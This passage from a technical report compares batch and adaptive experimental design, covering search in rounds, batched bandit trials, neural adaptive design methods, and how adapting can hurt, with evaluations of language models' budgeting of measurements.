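Under this condition, a* provides evidence at least as fast as any other experiment for every hypothesis against every rival. Devoting every run to a* is therefore best for every hypothesis, and Naghshvar and Javidi conclude that the adaptivity gain is zero. Their analysis concerns large penalties for error, but another argument works for any budget if the outcomes of repeated runs are independent given the true hypothesis. An investigator who runs only a* can imitate any adaptive policy. Each time the policy selects another experiment, the investigator transforms an outcome of a* into an outcome of that experiment and uses the result as the policy's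 input. Repeating a* is therefore at least as good as following the policy.

This argument holds for any goal, unlike the one about covariance. In the problem y = θd + ε, the setting d = 3 dominates every lower setting, because an investigator can simulate a run at any lower setting by rescaling the outcome at d = 3 and adding noise. Two runs at d = 3 are therefore best for any question about θ, as long as the score depends only on the quality of the final answer. With the three catalysts, no run dominates, because testing one reveals nothing about the other two.

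Adapting may also help little when there are only two hypotheses. Naghshvar and Javidi report an earlier proof that if the number of tests is fixed, the probability of error falls at the same exponential rate with and without adaptation. In their two-hypothesis example, the investigator who could not adapt needed about 31% more tests, but both investigators could stop early. So an ablation with equal numbers of runs may find little difference in a world with only two candidate mechanisms, although the rate is a less reliable guide when runs are few.

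With more hypotheses, it often helps to adapt, but frequent adaptation may not be necessary. Naghshvar and Javidi obtain the full gain for large penalties with a two-phase policy. It starts with tests that can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, then concentrates on tests that separate the leading hypothesis from the others.

### Sixteen positions in one to four rounds

The search for an object among 16 positions shows how many questions each extra look can save. The investigator asks questions of the form "is it above x?" but now receives answers only at the end of each round. Finding the object with certainty takes 15 questions in one round. With two rounds, the investigator can first ask whether the object is above 4, above 8 and above 12, then ask three questions about the four remaining positions, for a total of six. Three rounds reduce the total to five questions, and four rounds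 reduce it to four.

An investigator with only four questions can ask them in two rounds of two. The first round divides the row into groups of 5, 5 and 6 positions, and the second divides the correct group into three parts. The answers have nine possible combinations, so the investigator can name the correct position in nine of the 16 possible cases.

| Rounds | Questions needed for certainty | Positions named correctly with four questions | Information from four questions |
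|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 of 16 | 2.31 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 9 of 16 | 3.13 bits |
| 3 | 5 | 12 of 16 | 3.50 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 16 of 16 | 4 bits |

Whether one look at the results does nearly as well as full adaptivity depends on the metric. A second round provides 82% of the possible reduction in the number of questions, 48% of the possible gain in information and 36% of the possible gain in accuracy.

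For N positions, a round of k questions divides the remaining candidates into k + 1 groups. To be certain of the answer after r rounds, the investigator needs

(k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1) … (kᵣ + 1) ≥ N

The total number of questions is lowest when the rounds are about equal, so each factor is close to N^(1/r). The total is then

r × (N^(1/r) − 1)

or about r × N^(1/r) when there are many positions and few rounds. For a million positions, one round takes 999,999 questions, two take 1,998 and three take 297. With ten rounds the total falls to 30, and with twenty it reaches the minimum of 20. The first extra look saves nearly a million questions, while the last ten looks together save ten.

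Some problems of cause and effect have the same structure. Suppose 15 variables form a chain in which influence spreads outward from a single unknown source. Observation can reveal which variables are neighbours but not the direction of influence. If the investigator changes one variable and only its right-hand neighbour responds, the source is further left. If both neighbours respond, that variable is the source. Finding the source takes seven interventions in one round, on every second variable, four in two rounds, and three in three rounds. Looking at the results once therefore saves three interventions, and looking a second time saves only one more.

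### Clinical trials in a few batches

Theorists have studied limits on the number of rounds most thoroughly for multi-armed bandit problems, in which the outcome of every experiment counts. The name comes from slot machines with different odds. In a clinical trial, for example, each patient who receives the worse treatment loses some benefit. The regret is the total expected loss compared with giving everyone the best treatment.

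*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analyses trials with two treatments and T patients, in which results arrive only at the end of each batch. Its policy gives the treatments to equal numbers of patients until a statistical test shows that one is better, then uses only that treatment. If the test has not picked out a better treatment by the last batch, the policy gives all the remaining patients the one with the better average so far.

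The batch sizes follow from a simple calculation, which leaves out constants and logarithms. After t patients, a trial can miss a difference of about 1/√t between the treatments. If the next look comes after t′ patients, that missed difference can cost about t′/√t. The first batch, of size a, can cost about a. The best schedule makes these possible losses equal:

t₁ = a,  t₂ = a√t₁ = a^(3/2),  t₃ = a√t₂ = a^(7/4)

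With three batches, t₃ = T, so the worst-case regret is about a = T^(4/7). With M batches, it is about

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

Perchet and colleagues prove that no policy with M batches can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For a million patients, the formula gives these approximate values:

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
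| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| Fully adaptive | 1,000 |

The exponent approaches ½ so fast that about log log T batches, or about four for a million patients, are enough to match the fully adaptive rate.

But the batches have to be the right sizes. The best three-batch schedule puts the first look at the results after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000. With three equal batches, the first look would come after 333,333 patients, and half of them would have received the worse treatment, however large the difference between the treatments.

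Perchet and colleagues also compared their policy in simulations with UCB2, an algorithm that updates its choices much more often. UCB2 generally had lower regret, but with normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their policy did better with five batches than UCB2 did with about 50. In their example of a study that measures outcomes six months after treatment, their policy would take 1.5 years, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and 28 years.

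*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the results to any number of treatments. About log log T batches are necessary and sufficient to match the worst-case regret of a fully adaptive algorithm, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing when to look based on earlier results does not substantially change this number. In the paper's simulations with three treatments and 50,000 patients, an algorithm with four batches performed nearly as well as one that could adapt after every patient.

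A stricter standard requires more than a few batches. When one treatment is much better than the others, a fully adaptive investigator soon finds it, and the regret grows only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of patients. Gao and colleagues show that matching this rate takes nearly log T batches. With four batches and a million patients, their lower bound on the regret contains a factor of T^(1/4), or about 32. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) notes that order log T batches are enough for the optimal rate, so adapting after every patient can then reduce the regret by at most a constant factor.

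These theorems do not transfer directly to an agent that is scored only on its final answer, because that agent is not penalized for trying a bad option. Such an agent may also need more than a few rounds. In the tree problem of Jiang and colleagues, each result shows where to look next, so an agent that tests in large rounds wastes most of its tests on the wrong branches.

### Testing a language model repeatedly

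*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of adapting can depend on the question, even when the data are the same. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator has to repeat prompts to learn how reliably the model passes each one. Here the investigator is a statistical algorithm, and the language model is the system being studied.

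The goal is to estimate how many prompts the model passes with probability above a threshold, such as 0.95. The non-adaptive method goes through the prompts in a fixed order, so each gets the same number of repetitions. The greedy policy updates its estimates after every answer and repeats the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty about that number of prompts.

On MT-Bench, where a pass means a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, the greedy policy needed less than half as many answers. It needed 43–44% fewer on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and GAIA (questions that require web searches). On JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, adapting had no significant advantage at a threshold of 0.95.

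The model refused most of the JailbreakBench prompts more than 95% of the time, but confirming this for a single prompt with 95% confidence takes 58 refusals in a row under a uniform prior. The greedy policy therefore kept returning to largely the same prompts, and its allocation was little better than an equal one. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.95, 13 refusals in a row are enough, so the policy can leave the easy prompts and concentrate on the few whose refusal rates are still in doubt. At thresholds of 0.8 or below, it saved 54–84% of the fixed plan's budget on the same benchmark.

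Adapting also helped to compare two systems. In a simulation that allowed each system half as many answers as there were prompts, an adaptive rule identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for the fixed order.

### What to vary in an evaluation

In a world where the best batch plan scores as well as the best adaptive policy, an agent can ignore every result and still get the highest possible score. An evaluator then can't tell from equal scores in the two arms whether the agent can adapt. Before the test, the evaluator should estimate how much an agent could gain by adapting, using the exact menu, budget and score that the test will use.

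A world with no attainable gain can still be useful as a control. If an agent does better there in the sequential arm, it probably made a poor batch plan. The evaluator then has reason to suspect that poor planning also contributes to the difference between the arms in other worlds.

When responding to results can improve scores, testing intermediate numbers of rounds can reveal differences between agents that score the same with the fewest and the most rounds. Suppose two agents each have four questions about the 16 positions. Both name 5 of 16 correctly in one round and 9 in four rounds, so comparing only those two conditions would give them the same adaptivity gain. With two rounds, however, one agent scores 9 and the other scores 5. The first agent gets its whole gain from one look at the results. The second benefits only when it sees results more often, perhaps because it struggles to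 plan two questions together.

The best possible scores for one, two, three and four rounds are 5, 9, 12 and 16, and they serve as references. Reaching them requires the best round sizes. For example, two questions followed by two can identify nine positions, but one followed by three can identify only eight. If the evaluator fixes the round sizes, the reference score must be calculated for those sizes.

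Testing an agent with an intermediate number of rounds also shows whether running experiments one at a time is worth the extra time. In the laboratory with five vessels and day-long reactions, five experiments take five days one at a time but two days in two rounds. If an agent does equally well both ways, the laboratory can use two rounds and save three days without losing the benefit of adapting.

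## How large is the gap when designs are computed by algorithm?

For the 16 positions, counting is enough to find the best batch plan and the best adaptive policy. When settings are continuous and outcomes are noisy, researchers can rarely find either exactly, so they search for both by computer and compare the best ones they find. The search algorithms use the true prior and noise distribution, so any difference between batch and adaptive scores comes from the problem or from the quality of the search. Most scores below are expected information gains in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

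### How the computer searches

To compute a batch plan, Foster and colleagues treat T experiments as one large experiment. If each measurement can be taken anywhere in a plane, a batch of 30 is a list of 60 coordinates. The computer starts with some list, estimates how the expected information would change if each number changed slightly, shifts all the numbers in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

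For the adaptive arm, Deep Adaptive Design (DAD) trains a neural network that takes in the history of settings and outcomes and returns the next setting. Each training step draws a hypothetical truth from the prior. The network chooses a setting, a simulator returns an outcome, and the two alternate until the budget runs out. A gradient calculation then adjusts the network's weights to increase the information from the whole sequence, so the network can learn to start with a measurement that is useful mainly because it makes later ones more informative.

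The network turns each pair of setting and outcome into a list of 16 numbers, then adds these lists together before choosing the next experiment. The sum is the same in any order, so it discards the order of the experiments. Foster and colleagues prove that discarding the order loses nothing if the outcomes are independent given the truth, because the best next experiment then doesn't depend on it.

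Nearly all the computation happens before the first real experiment. In a task with 30 measurements, the trained network selected all of them in 0.05 seconds, while a greedy method that recalculated its estimates after every result took about two and a half hours.

### Bounding the information from both sides

The expected information gain is the average, over simulated truths θ₀ and histories h, of

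log [ p(h | θ₀) / p(h) ]

The numerator is the probability of the outcomes under the truth that produced them. The denominator is their average probability over every truth the prior allows, and most problems have no formula for it. Foster and colleagues therefore draw L other candidates from the prior and estimate the denominator in two ways:

lower bound: log [ p(h | θ₀) / average of p(h | θ₀), p(h | θ₁), …, p(h | θ_L) ]

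upper bound: log [ p(h | θ₀) / average of p(h | θ₁), …, p(h | θ_L) ]

The first average includes θ₀, which usually predicts the outcomes far better than a random candidate, so the denominator tends to be too large and the estimate too low. The second average leaves θ₀ out. A limited sample then often misses the few candidates that predict the outcomes well, so the estimate tends to be too high. On average the true value lies between the two estimates, and both approach it as L grows.

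The lower bound cannot exceed log(L + 1), which is 13.1 nats for 500,000 candidates. When a policy gathers nearly that much information, its lower bound is well below the true amount. The adaptive policy usually gathers more, so comparing two lower bounds tends to understate its advantage. A cautious comparison uses the adaptive policy's lower bound and the batch plan's upper bound.

### Three problems with very different gains

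Foster and colleagues tested their method on three problems in 2021. Each range in the table runs from the lower bound to the upper bound.

| Problem | Experiments | Batch plan | Adaptive network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 8.84–8.91 | 10.93–12.38 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Delay-discounting questions | 20 | 2.52 | 5.02–5.12 | 2.0 |
| Death process | 4 | 2.02 | 2.11 | 1.04 |

In the first problem, two sources lie somewhere in a plane, and each emits a signal that weakens with the square of distance. A measurement returns the total signal at a chosen point, with noise. Measuring at random points yields 8.30 nats. Optimizing the fixed plan adds about half a nat, and adapting to results adds at least two more nats.

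The reason is that measurements locate a source more precisely from close by. With this level of noise, a reading near one source determines the distance to it within about 25%, which is an error of 0.25 units from one unit away but only 0.025 units from a tenth of a unit away. Close measurements are the most valuable, but to make them the investigator has to know roughly where the source is. The trained network begins by measuring along a spiral, and when it detects a strong signal it takes several measurements close together. The fixed plan spreads its points evenly, so it gets close to a source only by chance.

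The second problem comes from psychology. A participant answers 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", and the investigator wants to know how quickly delayed money loses value for that person. In the model, £100 in D days is worth 100/(1 + kD) today, where k measures impatience. Someone who never makes mistakes chooses to wait whenever

k < (100/R − 1) / D

So every question, whatever its R and D, tests whether k is below some threshold. A fixed list does badly here, as it did with the "above x?" questions about the 16 positions. Twenty thresholds chosen in advance can yield at most log 21 = 3.04 nats, while repeated halving could yield 20 × log 2 = 13.9 nats.

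The simulated participants make mistakes, especially when the two offers are close in value, and the investigator has to learn how erratic each person is. Both keep the adaptive network far below 13.9 nats, but it still gets twice as much information as the fixed plan. The prior is very wide. For a typical participant, £100 loses half its value after about 70 days, but for the middle 95% this takes anywhere from four days to more than three years. For any one person, the answers to most questions on a fixed list are therefore easy to predict.

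In the third problem, called a death process, healthy individuals become infected at an unknown rate θ. The investigator picks four times at which to count the infected, each time in a new group of 50. The best time is about 1.6/θ, when 80% of the group is infected. An early estimate of θ therefore helps in choosing later times, but four reasonable times chosen in advance are nearly as good. Counting at half the best time still provides 80% of the maximum Fisher information, and counting at twice the best time provides 68%. Information in nats depends on the logarithm of precision, so even losing a third of the Fisher information reduces the information gained by only about 0.2 nats.

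Adapting also requires early results informative enough to guide later choices. In *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design*, Ivanova, Foster and colleagues (2021) varied the number of unknown coordinates in the source location problem, with a budget of ten measurements. With four unknown coordinates, the best batch plan scored 5.55 nats and DAD scored 7.97. With 20, the scores were 0.80 and 0.94. In higher dimensions it is harder to infer a source's direction from signal strength, so early results provide little guidance for later measurements.

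The two papers together also show that extra measurements can make up for not adapting. In the version with four coordinates, ten adaptive measurements yielded about 8 nats, while 30 fixed measurements yielded more than 8.8. An investigator who can make 30 measurements at once in the time it takes to make ten in sequence would learn more from the fixed plan.

### Replanning once in the middle

Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, measured how much can be gained by looking at the results just once. Their Step-Static method optimizes the first few experiments as a batch, runs them, and uses the results to optimize the remaining experiments as a second batch. In this report's terms, it has two rounds.

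Step-DAD starts with a trained DAD network and also pauses once to train it further for the remaining experiments, using beliefs based on the actual results. DAD already responds to every result, so Step-DAD adds computation but no feedback. The added training targets the one history that occurred instead of all the histories that might have occurred.

| Method | Source location, 10 measurements | Economic preferences, 10 questions | Delay discounting, 20 questions |
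|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.61 | 2.49 | 2.25 |
| Static (batch plan) | 3.95 | 9.28–11.18 | 2.52 |
| Step-Static | 3.97 | 13.01–13.68 | – |
| Greedy | – | 13.33 | 4.45–4.54 |
| DAD | 7.04–7.09 | 10.18–11.48 | 4.78–4.81 |
| Step-DAD | 7.76 | 13.88–14.62 | 6.71–6.72 |

The source location task here has one source. Step-Static paused after six of the ten measurements in that task, and after five of the ten questions about economic preferences. Hedman and colleagues used only 16 simulated histories to evaluate each method that pauses, compared with 2,048 for most of the others, because these methods need a separate optimization for every history.

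In the economic preference model, a participant compares two baskets of three goods and moves a slider towards the better one. Replanning once raised the score by at least 1.8 nats, roughly three quarters of the improvement from the batch plan to Step-DAD. The slider's limited range probably explains this gain. When one basket is much better, the slider reaches its end and shows only which basket the participant prefers. For a participant of typical sensitivity, this happens when the baskets' values differ by about six units, although the quantity of each good can range from 0 to 100. When the baskets are nearly equal in value, the slider stops before either end, and its position measures the difference precisely. Five answers may be enough to learn which baskets this participant finds nearly equal, and the second batch can then use such pairs.

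In source location, replanning once added 0.03 nats, which is within the margin of error, while DAD added more than three. A rough calculation suggests that replanning once could add more than this. The static score of 3.95 nats means that ten fixed measurements reduce the uncertainty in each coordinate from 1 to about 0.14. Six would reduce it to about 0.2. Suppose the investigator then places the other four on different sides of the remaining region, each about 0.4 from its centre. With errors of 25% of the distance, these four should locate the source to within 0.1 in each coordinate, for a total of at least 4.6 nats. Step-Static scored only 3.97, so its search probably failed to find a good second batch.

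### Responding to results and planning ahead

In the 2021 source location task, the greedy method used every result but still did no better than the fixed plan, scoring 8.78 nats (standard error 0.14) against 8.84. One likely cause is that the method approximated the plausible source locations with a simple distribution, which distorted them. A reading indicates how far away a source is but not in which direction, so the plausible locations form a ring, and two sources produce even more complicated shapes. In the ten-measurement version of Ivanova and colleagues, the same kind of greedy method scored 4.64, below even random placement at 4.79, and they also blame the approximation. In delay discounting, a greedy method with a more flexible approximation came much closer to DAD.

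But better beliefs would not have removed the whole deficit. Foster and colleagues also tested a problem small enough for them to compute the greedy choice exactly, with one source on a line and two measurements. The greedy policy measures first at the centre of the prior, and is then equally likely to measure on either side. The trained network measures first at about −0.4 and then to the right of that point. The network gained more information in total, even though its first measurement gave less information by itself.

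Shen and Huan separate the value of feedback from the value of planning ahead by training all three kinds of design with one algorithm. In the batch version, the network receives no record of earlier results. For the greedy version, they train the same network to maximize only the immediate reward of each experiment. A vehicle carrying a sensor must find the source of a chemical plume while a wind towards the upper right grows stronger. The table gives the average score over 10,000 simulated runs.

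| Task | Batch | Greedy | Fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measurements | 1.264 | 1.178 | 1.344 |
| Four measurements | 2.856 | 3.057 | 3.435 |

With two measurements, the batch plan beats the greedy policy. The greedy policy first sends the vehicle to the lower left of its starting point, the best place for a single early measurement. By the second measurement, the wind has made the upper right more informative, but the vehicle can move only a limited distance. The batch plan and the fully sequential policy both send it toward the upper right from the start. The sequential policy can also adjust the second move based on the first reading, but that is its only chance to respond, and feedback adds just 0.08 nats.

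With four measurements, the greedy policy overtakes the batch plan. The batch plan still makes the better first move, towards a corner where the reading narrows the source's possible locations to half a ring instead of a full one. But the rest of its path is fixed, while the greedy policy chooses each of its three remaining moves using the readings so far. The fully sequential policy scores 20% more than the batch plan, up from 6% with two measurements. The larger measurement budget may not be the only reason for the increase, since this version also has two more unknowns, the source's strength and width, and deducts a penalty for moving the vehicle.

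### Gaps between imperfect optimizers

None of these experiments is guaranteed to have found the best adaptive policy or the best batch plan. A suboptimal adaptive policy makes the measured gap too small, and a suboptimal batch plan makes it too large. The upper bounds on information do not solve this problem, because they apply only to the plan the search found, and a better plan may exist.

In the economic preference model, DAD scored at most 11.48 nats even though it could respond to every answer, while Step-Static looked at the answers only once and scored at least 13.01. Hedman and colleagues explain that the slider's end points make the score change abruptly, which often leaves training stuck at a solution that small adjustments cannot improve.

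A stable result also doesn't show that a search has succeeded. Foster and colleagues trained 16 networks for source location, and the networks' average scores varied little. Hedman and colleagues stopped training their DAD network on the same problem when further training no longer helped much, yet Step-DAD then gained another 0.7 nats. In delay discounting, the best adaptive score rose from 2.0 times the batch score in 2021 to 2.7 times in 2025, with the same questions and participants and an unchanged batch score of 2.52.

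Some of the measured gain depends on how the network is built. Ivanova and colleagues replaced the simple sum over past experiments with attention, which lets a network weigh each past experiment in relation to the others. In source location, this raised the adaptive score from 7.14 to 7.75 nats and the apparent advantage over the batch plan from 1.6 to 2.2 nats. *JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2025) trains the network that chooses experiments together with one that estimates the posterior. It reports results that match or exceed those of earlier methods on several benchmarks, so higher scores than those from 2021 are possible.

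Looking further ahead does not always bring a search closer to the best policy. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) studies a planner that simulates possible outcomes, updates its approximate beliefs as if they had occurred, and continues planning from those beliefs. In source location, the simulated beliefs became less accurate with each additional step.

A weak batch plan can exaggerate the gap just as easily. One fixed design in the delay-discounting comparison, a questionnaire written by a psychologist, yields 1.86 nats, less than random questions do. The 2021 network yields 2.7 times as much information as this questionnaire, but only about twice as much as the optimized plan.

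Even two optimized batch plans can differ by more than the gain from adapting. Ivanova and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in which the investigator chooses five times to count infections. Two algorithms for batch plans scored 3.40 and 3.75 nats, and two versions of their adaptive method scored 3.87 and 3.92. Adapting therefore gained between 0.12 and 0.52 nats, depending on which batch and adaptive scores are compared. Some of this variation may come from the measurement, because in this problem the lower bound depends on a trained network.

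When the search algorithm is imperfect, batch selection can even outperform sequential selection. In Jiang and colleagues' active search experiments, results generally got worse as batches grew, as the theory predicts. But in one comparison, a policy that tested five compounds at a time found significantly more targets than its one-at-a-time version (p = 0.02). The researchers suspect that larger batches forced their algorithm to explore more, which made up for a weakness in the sequential version.

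Using one algorithm for both arms, as Shen and Huan do, reduces the risk of comparing a good optimizer with a poor one. *Online Bayesian Experimental Design for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2025) does the same for systems that change over time. Its batch arm uses a non-adaptive version of the paper's method to optimize the whole sequence in advance. The match is still imperfect, because searching for a list of 60 numbers and searching for a rule that covers every possible history differ greatly in difficulty. It helps to run several optimizers for each arm and keep that arm's best result.

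An evaluator who uses such scores as a reference for an AI agent should treat them as known to be attainable. If the agent gains less from adapting than the algorithm does, the agent may have failed to use the results, or a poor batch plan may have inflated the algorithm's gain. If the agent scores higher than the algorithm in the sequential arm, the agent has found a better policy than the algorithm's search did, and the reference was too low.

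## Can adapting to results make the outcome worse?

The guarantee that adapting never lowers the average score applies only to the best adaptive policy and the best batch plan, and a real agent seldom has either. Suppose its score is s_seq below the best possible score in the sequential arm and s_batch below it in the batch arm. The evaluator then measures

sequential score − batch score = adaptivity gain − s_seq + s_batch

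This difference is negative if the agent's shortfall in the sequential arm exceeds its shortfall in the batch arm by more than the adaptivity gain. In a world where adapting can gain little, using results slightly poorly is enough to make it negative. An agent with a negative difference would have done better to follow its batch plan from the start and ignore every result.

Adapting to results can make the outcome worse if the agent chooses experiments without planning ahead, relies on a wrong model, or reacts too strongly to noise. The final analysis can also put the sequential arm at a disadvantage, even when the agent has chosen good experiments.

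### Choosing one experiment at a time

Foster and colleagues illustrate short-sighted choice with two cut points that should divide a line from 0 to 1 as evenly as possible. A greedy investigator puts the first cut at 1/2 and the second at 1/4 or 3/4. An investigator who plans both together puts them at 1/3 and 2/3. If the cuts serve to locate an object that is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the information gained is:

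greedy: ½ × log₂ 2 + 2 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits

joint: 3 × ⅓ × log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits

Neither investigator sees a result before placing the second cut, so this compares two ways of choosing and does not measure the value of feedback. An investigator who learns which side of 1/2 the object is on can halve that side and gain 2 bits. The sequential arm then beats the batch arm by 0.415 bits, because feedback adds 0.5 bits and choosing the cuts separately loses 0.085. An evaluator can separate the two effects with a withheld-feedback control, in which the agent chooses in rounds but never sees the outcomes. A greedy agent would gain 1.5 bits in this control.

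In other problems, the loss from short-sighted choice is larger than the gain from feedback. One example is the earlier problem of whether two catalysts have the same mechanism. A batch plan that tests both gains 1 bit, but a single test gains nothing. If the agent can also run a crude comparison of the catalysts that yields 0.1 bits per run, a greedy agent with two experiments runs the comparison twice. It gains at most 0.2 bits, although it sees every result.

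Short-sighted choice should show up in the first experiment, before the agent has seen any results. In the sequential arm, the agent starts with the experiment that is best by itself, while in the batch arm it starts with one that fits the rest of the plan. The sequential arm's resulting deficit does not depend on noise or on a wrong model. It often shrinks as the budget grows, because the agent has more chances to use feedback. In Shen and Huan's search for a chemical plume, the greedy policy did worse than the batch plan with two measurements and better with four.

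### Relying on a wrong model

A batch agent uses its model of the world once, to write its plan, but an adaptive agent uses its model again after every result. Suppose two agents look for an object among 16 positions with up to 15 questions of the form "is it above x?". Both believe that every answer is correct, but one in ten is wrong. The batch agent asks all 15 questions. The adaptive agent halves the remaining positions four times, concludes that it has found the object, and sees no value in asking anything else.

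The evaluator then applies the same final analysis to both agents' answers, allowing for the true error rate. It names the right position 66% of the time from the sequential agent's answers (0.9⁴) and 74% of the time from the batch agent's, because the answers to neighbouring questions provide a partial check on one another. An agent that knew about the errors could ask each halving question three times and accept the majority answer, which would find the object 89% of the time with only 12 questions. Adapting therefore does about 15 percentage points better than this batch plan when the agent's model accounts for errors, and 8 points worse when it doesn't.

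Hedman and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior in their source location problem. They trained the DAD network, which responds to every reading, on sources drawn from one distribution and evaluated it on sources drawn from another. As the difference between the distributions grew, the network's information gain fell to about zero. Step-DAD, which retrains the network on updated beliefs partway through the experiment, still gained information.

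A likely reason is that the network measured where the training sources had been. Each source adds to a constant background signal, but a source ten units away raises the total by only about 10%, much less than the typical noise. The network then has little to respond to, and its readings may be unlike any in its training.

However, Hedman and colleagues compared only the two adaptive methods under the shifted prior, so this experiment does not show that a batch plan would have done better. A static plan designed for the same wrong prior would also measure in the wrong region and might yield just as little information. Unlike the network, though, it is protected from unfamiliar readings because they cannot change what it measures next.

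An evaluator would have to run both arms at several degrees of mismatch to find out whether a wrong model makes adapting harmful. The sequential arm should outperform the batch arm when the world fits the agent's assumptions and fall behind as the mismatch grows. The agent's later experiments may also cluster in one place, as Rainforth and colleagues warned. A larger budget won't necessarily help. In the example with 16 positions, the sequential agent had 11 questions left but judged that they would be of no use.

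### Reacting to noise

An agent with a correct model can still react too strongly to a single result. Suppose catalyst A works in 60% of runs and catalyst B in 40%, and an agent has ten runs to find the better one. A batch plan that runs each catalyst five times and compares their success rates selects A 73% of the time. Another agent runs each catalyst once, then gives the remaining eight runs to whichever is ahead, tossing a coin if they are tied. If A fails its first run and B succeeds, this agent never tests A again. It selects A only 60% of the time, no more often than if it had stopped after two runs.

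Azizi and colleagues suspect a similar weakness in some published algorithms. They simulated a search for the best of 16 options with 320 noisy runs, a problem for which they consider a static allocation optimal. Three adaptive algorithms did no better when the best option's lead grew, probably because they adapted to early rewards too soon.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied how language models divide a budget between testing new candidates and repeating measurements. The task imitates a search for a better protein. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, which gives 160,000 possibilities. Only the best 7% are viable, and the simulator rejects orders for the rest. A campaign has 15 rounds of four measurements. About 15% of valid orders fail, and the others return the candidate's true value with a typical error of 7.3%. The model sees the full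 record before each round. At the end, it nominates one candidate, which the simulator scores on its true value.

The models had no tools and used little or no step-by-step reasoning. The table shows their results on an artificial landscape where the best candidate is worth 8.76. The guessing rule is a script that re-tests its current best candidate once per round and otherwise tries one-letter changes to it. "Exploration loss" is the difference in value between the best candidate in the landscape and the best candidate measured. "Selection loss" is the difference in value between the best one measured and the final pick.

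| Agent | Share of repeats | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

All five models did worse than the script, for different reasons. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their budget to repeat measurements. They chose well among the candidates they had measured, but had measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the script but often chose the wrong candidate. In 78% of its campaigns, it had measured its final pick only once.

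Even with exact readings, the three models spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on candidates they had already ordered, so noise does not explain the excess repeats. The models seem to have run out of new candidates worth trying. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten promising untried candidates, the share of repeats fell by 18 to 31 percentage points. Giving them a running summary of the readings changed that share by less than five points.

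For Gemini 3.1 Pro, noise was a large part of the problem. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns and used the last round to re-test its top three candidates, which recovered about 23% of the selection loss. One round cannot recover much more, because the model ended its campaigns with dozens of candidates it had measured only once.

The study has no batch arm, and the guessing rule also responds to results, so the study shows that these models use feedback poorly but not that they would do better without it. Some of them plausibly would. On a landscape built from a real protein, GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements, and its final pick had a value of 0.84, compared with 6.09 for the guessing rule. About 46% of the one-letter changes to a viable candidate on that landscape are also viable. If the starting candidate is typical, a batch plan of 60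 such changes to it would include about 27 viable ones. But the plan could not build on the best of them, so only a test could show which arm would do better.

If an agent trusts lucky readings, its deficit in the sequential arm should grow with noise, mainly through selection loss, and disappear when readings are exact. An agent that repeats measurements because it lacks ideas should lose through poor exploration, whether or not the readings are noisy.

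### Analysing data that an adaptive agent collected

Suppose two catalysts each work half the time. An agent runs each once, then gives a third run to the one with the better result, or to catalyst 1 if they tie. There are four equally likely starts:

| Catalyst 1 | Catalyst 2 | Third run | Catalyst 1's expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Catalyst 1 | 0.25 |
| Works | Works | Catalyst 1 | 0.75 |
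| Works | Fails | Catalyst 1 | 0.75 |
| Fails | Works | Catalyst 2 | 0 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, which is 1/16 below the true success rate. If catalyst 1's first result is good, the agent runs it again, which tends to bring its average back down. After a bad first result, the agent can stop testing it, and the low average is left uncorrected. Catalyst 2's average is too low by the same amount.

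The example comes from *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), which proves a general version. An option's average is too low, in expectation, if the policy favours options that have done well so far and if, when it passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. The bias is zero only if the number of runs an option gets does not depend on that option's own results, as in a batch plan. By symmetry, a policy that keeps returning to options that have done badly makes their averages too high.

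The bias can also distort comparisons. If the catalysts' true success rates are 0.9 and 0.8, the expected averages are too low by 0.036 and 0.008, according to the formulas of Nie and colleagues. The expected difference between the averages is then 0.072 instead of 0.1.

One correction is to estimate success rates from data that never influence the agent's choices, but this uses part of the budget. Nie and colleagues also propose conditional maximum likelihood, which finds the success rates that best explain the results given the choices the policy made. Other methods weight each result using the probability that the policy would choose that experiment. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) that such methods assume the selection rule is known. An evaluator could estimate a language-model agent's selection probabilities by running the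 agent many times from the same record.

A Bayesian analysis needs no correction if its model is right. Let h be the full record of settings and outcomes, and let π(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) be the probability that the agent chooses setting xₜ after seeing the record so far. Then:

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × Πₜ π(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) × p(yₜ | θ, xₜ)

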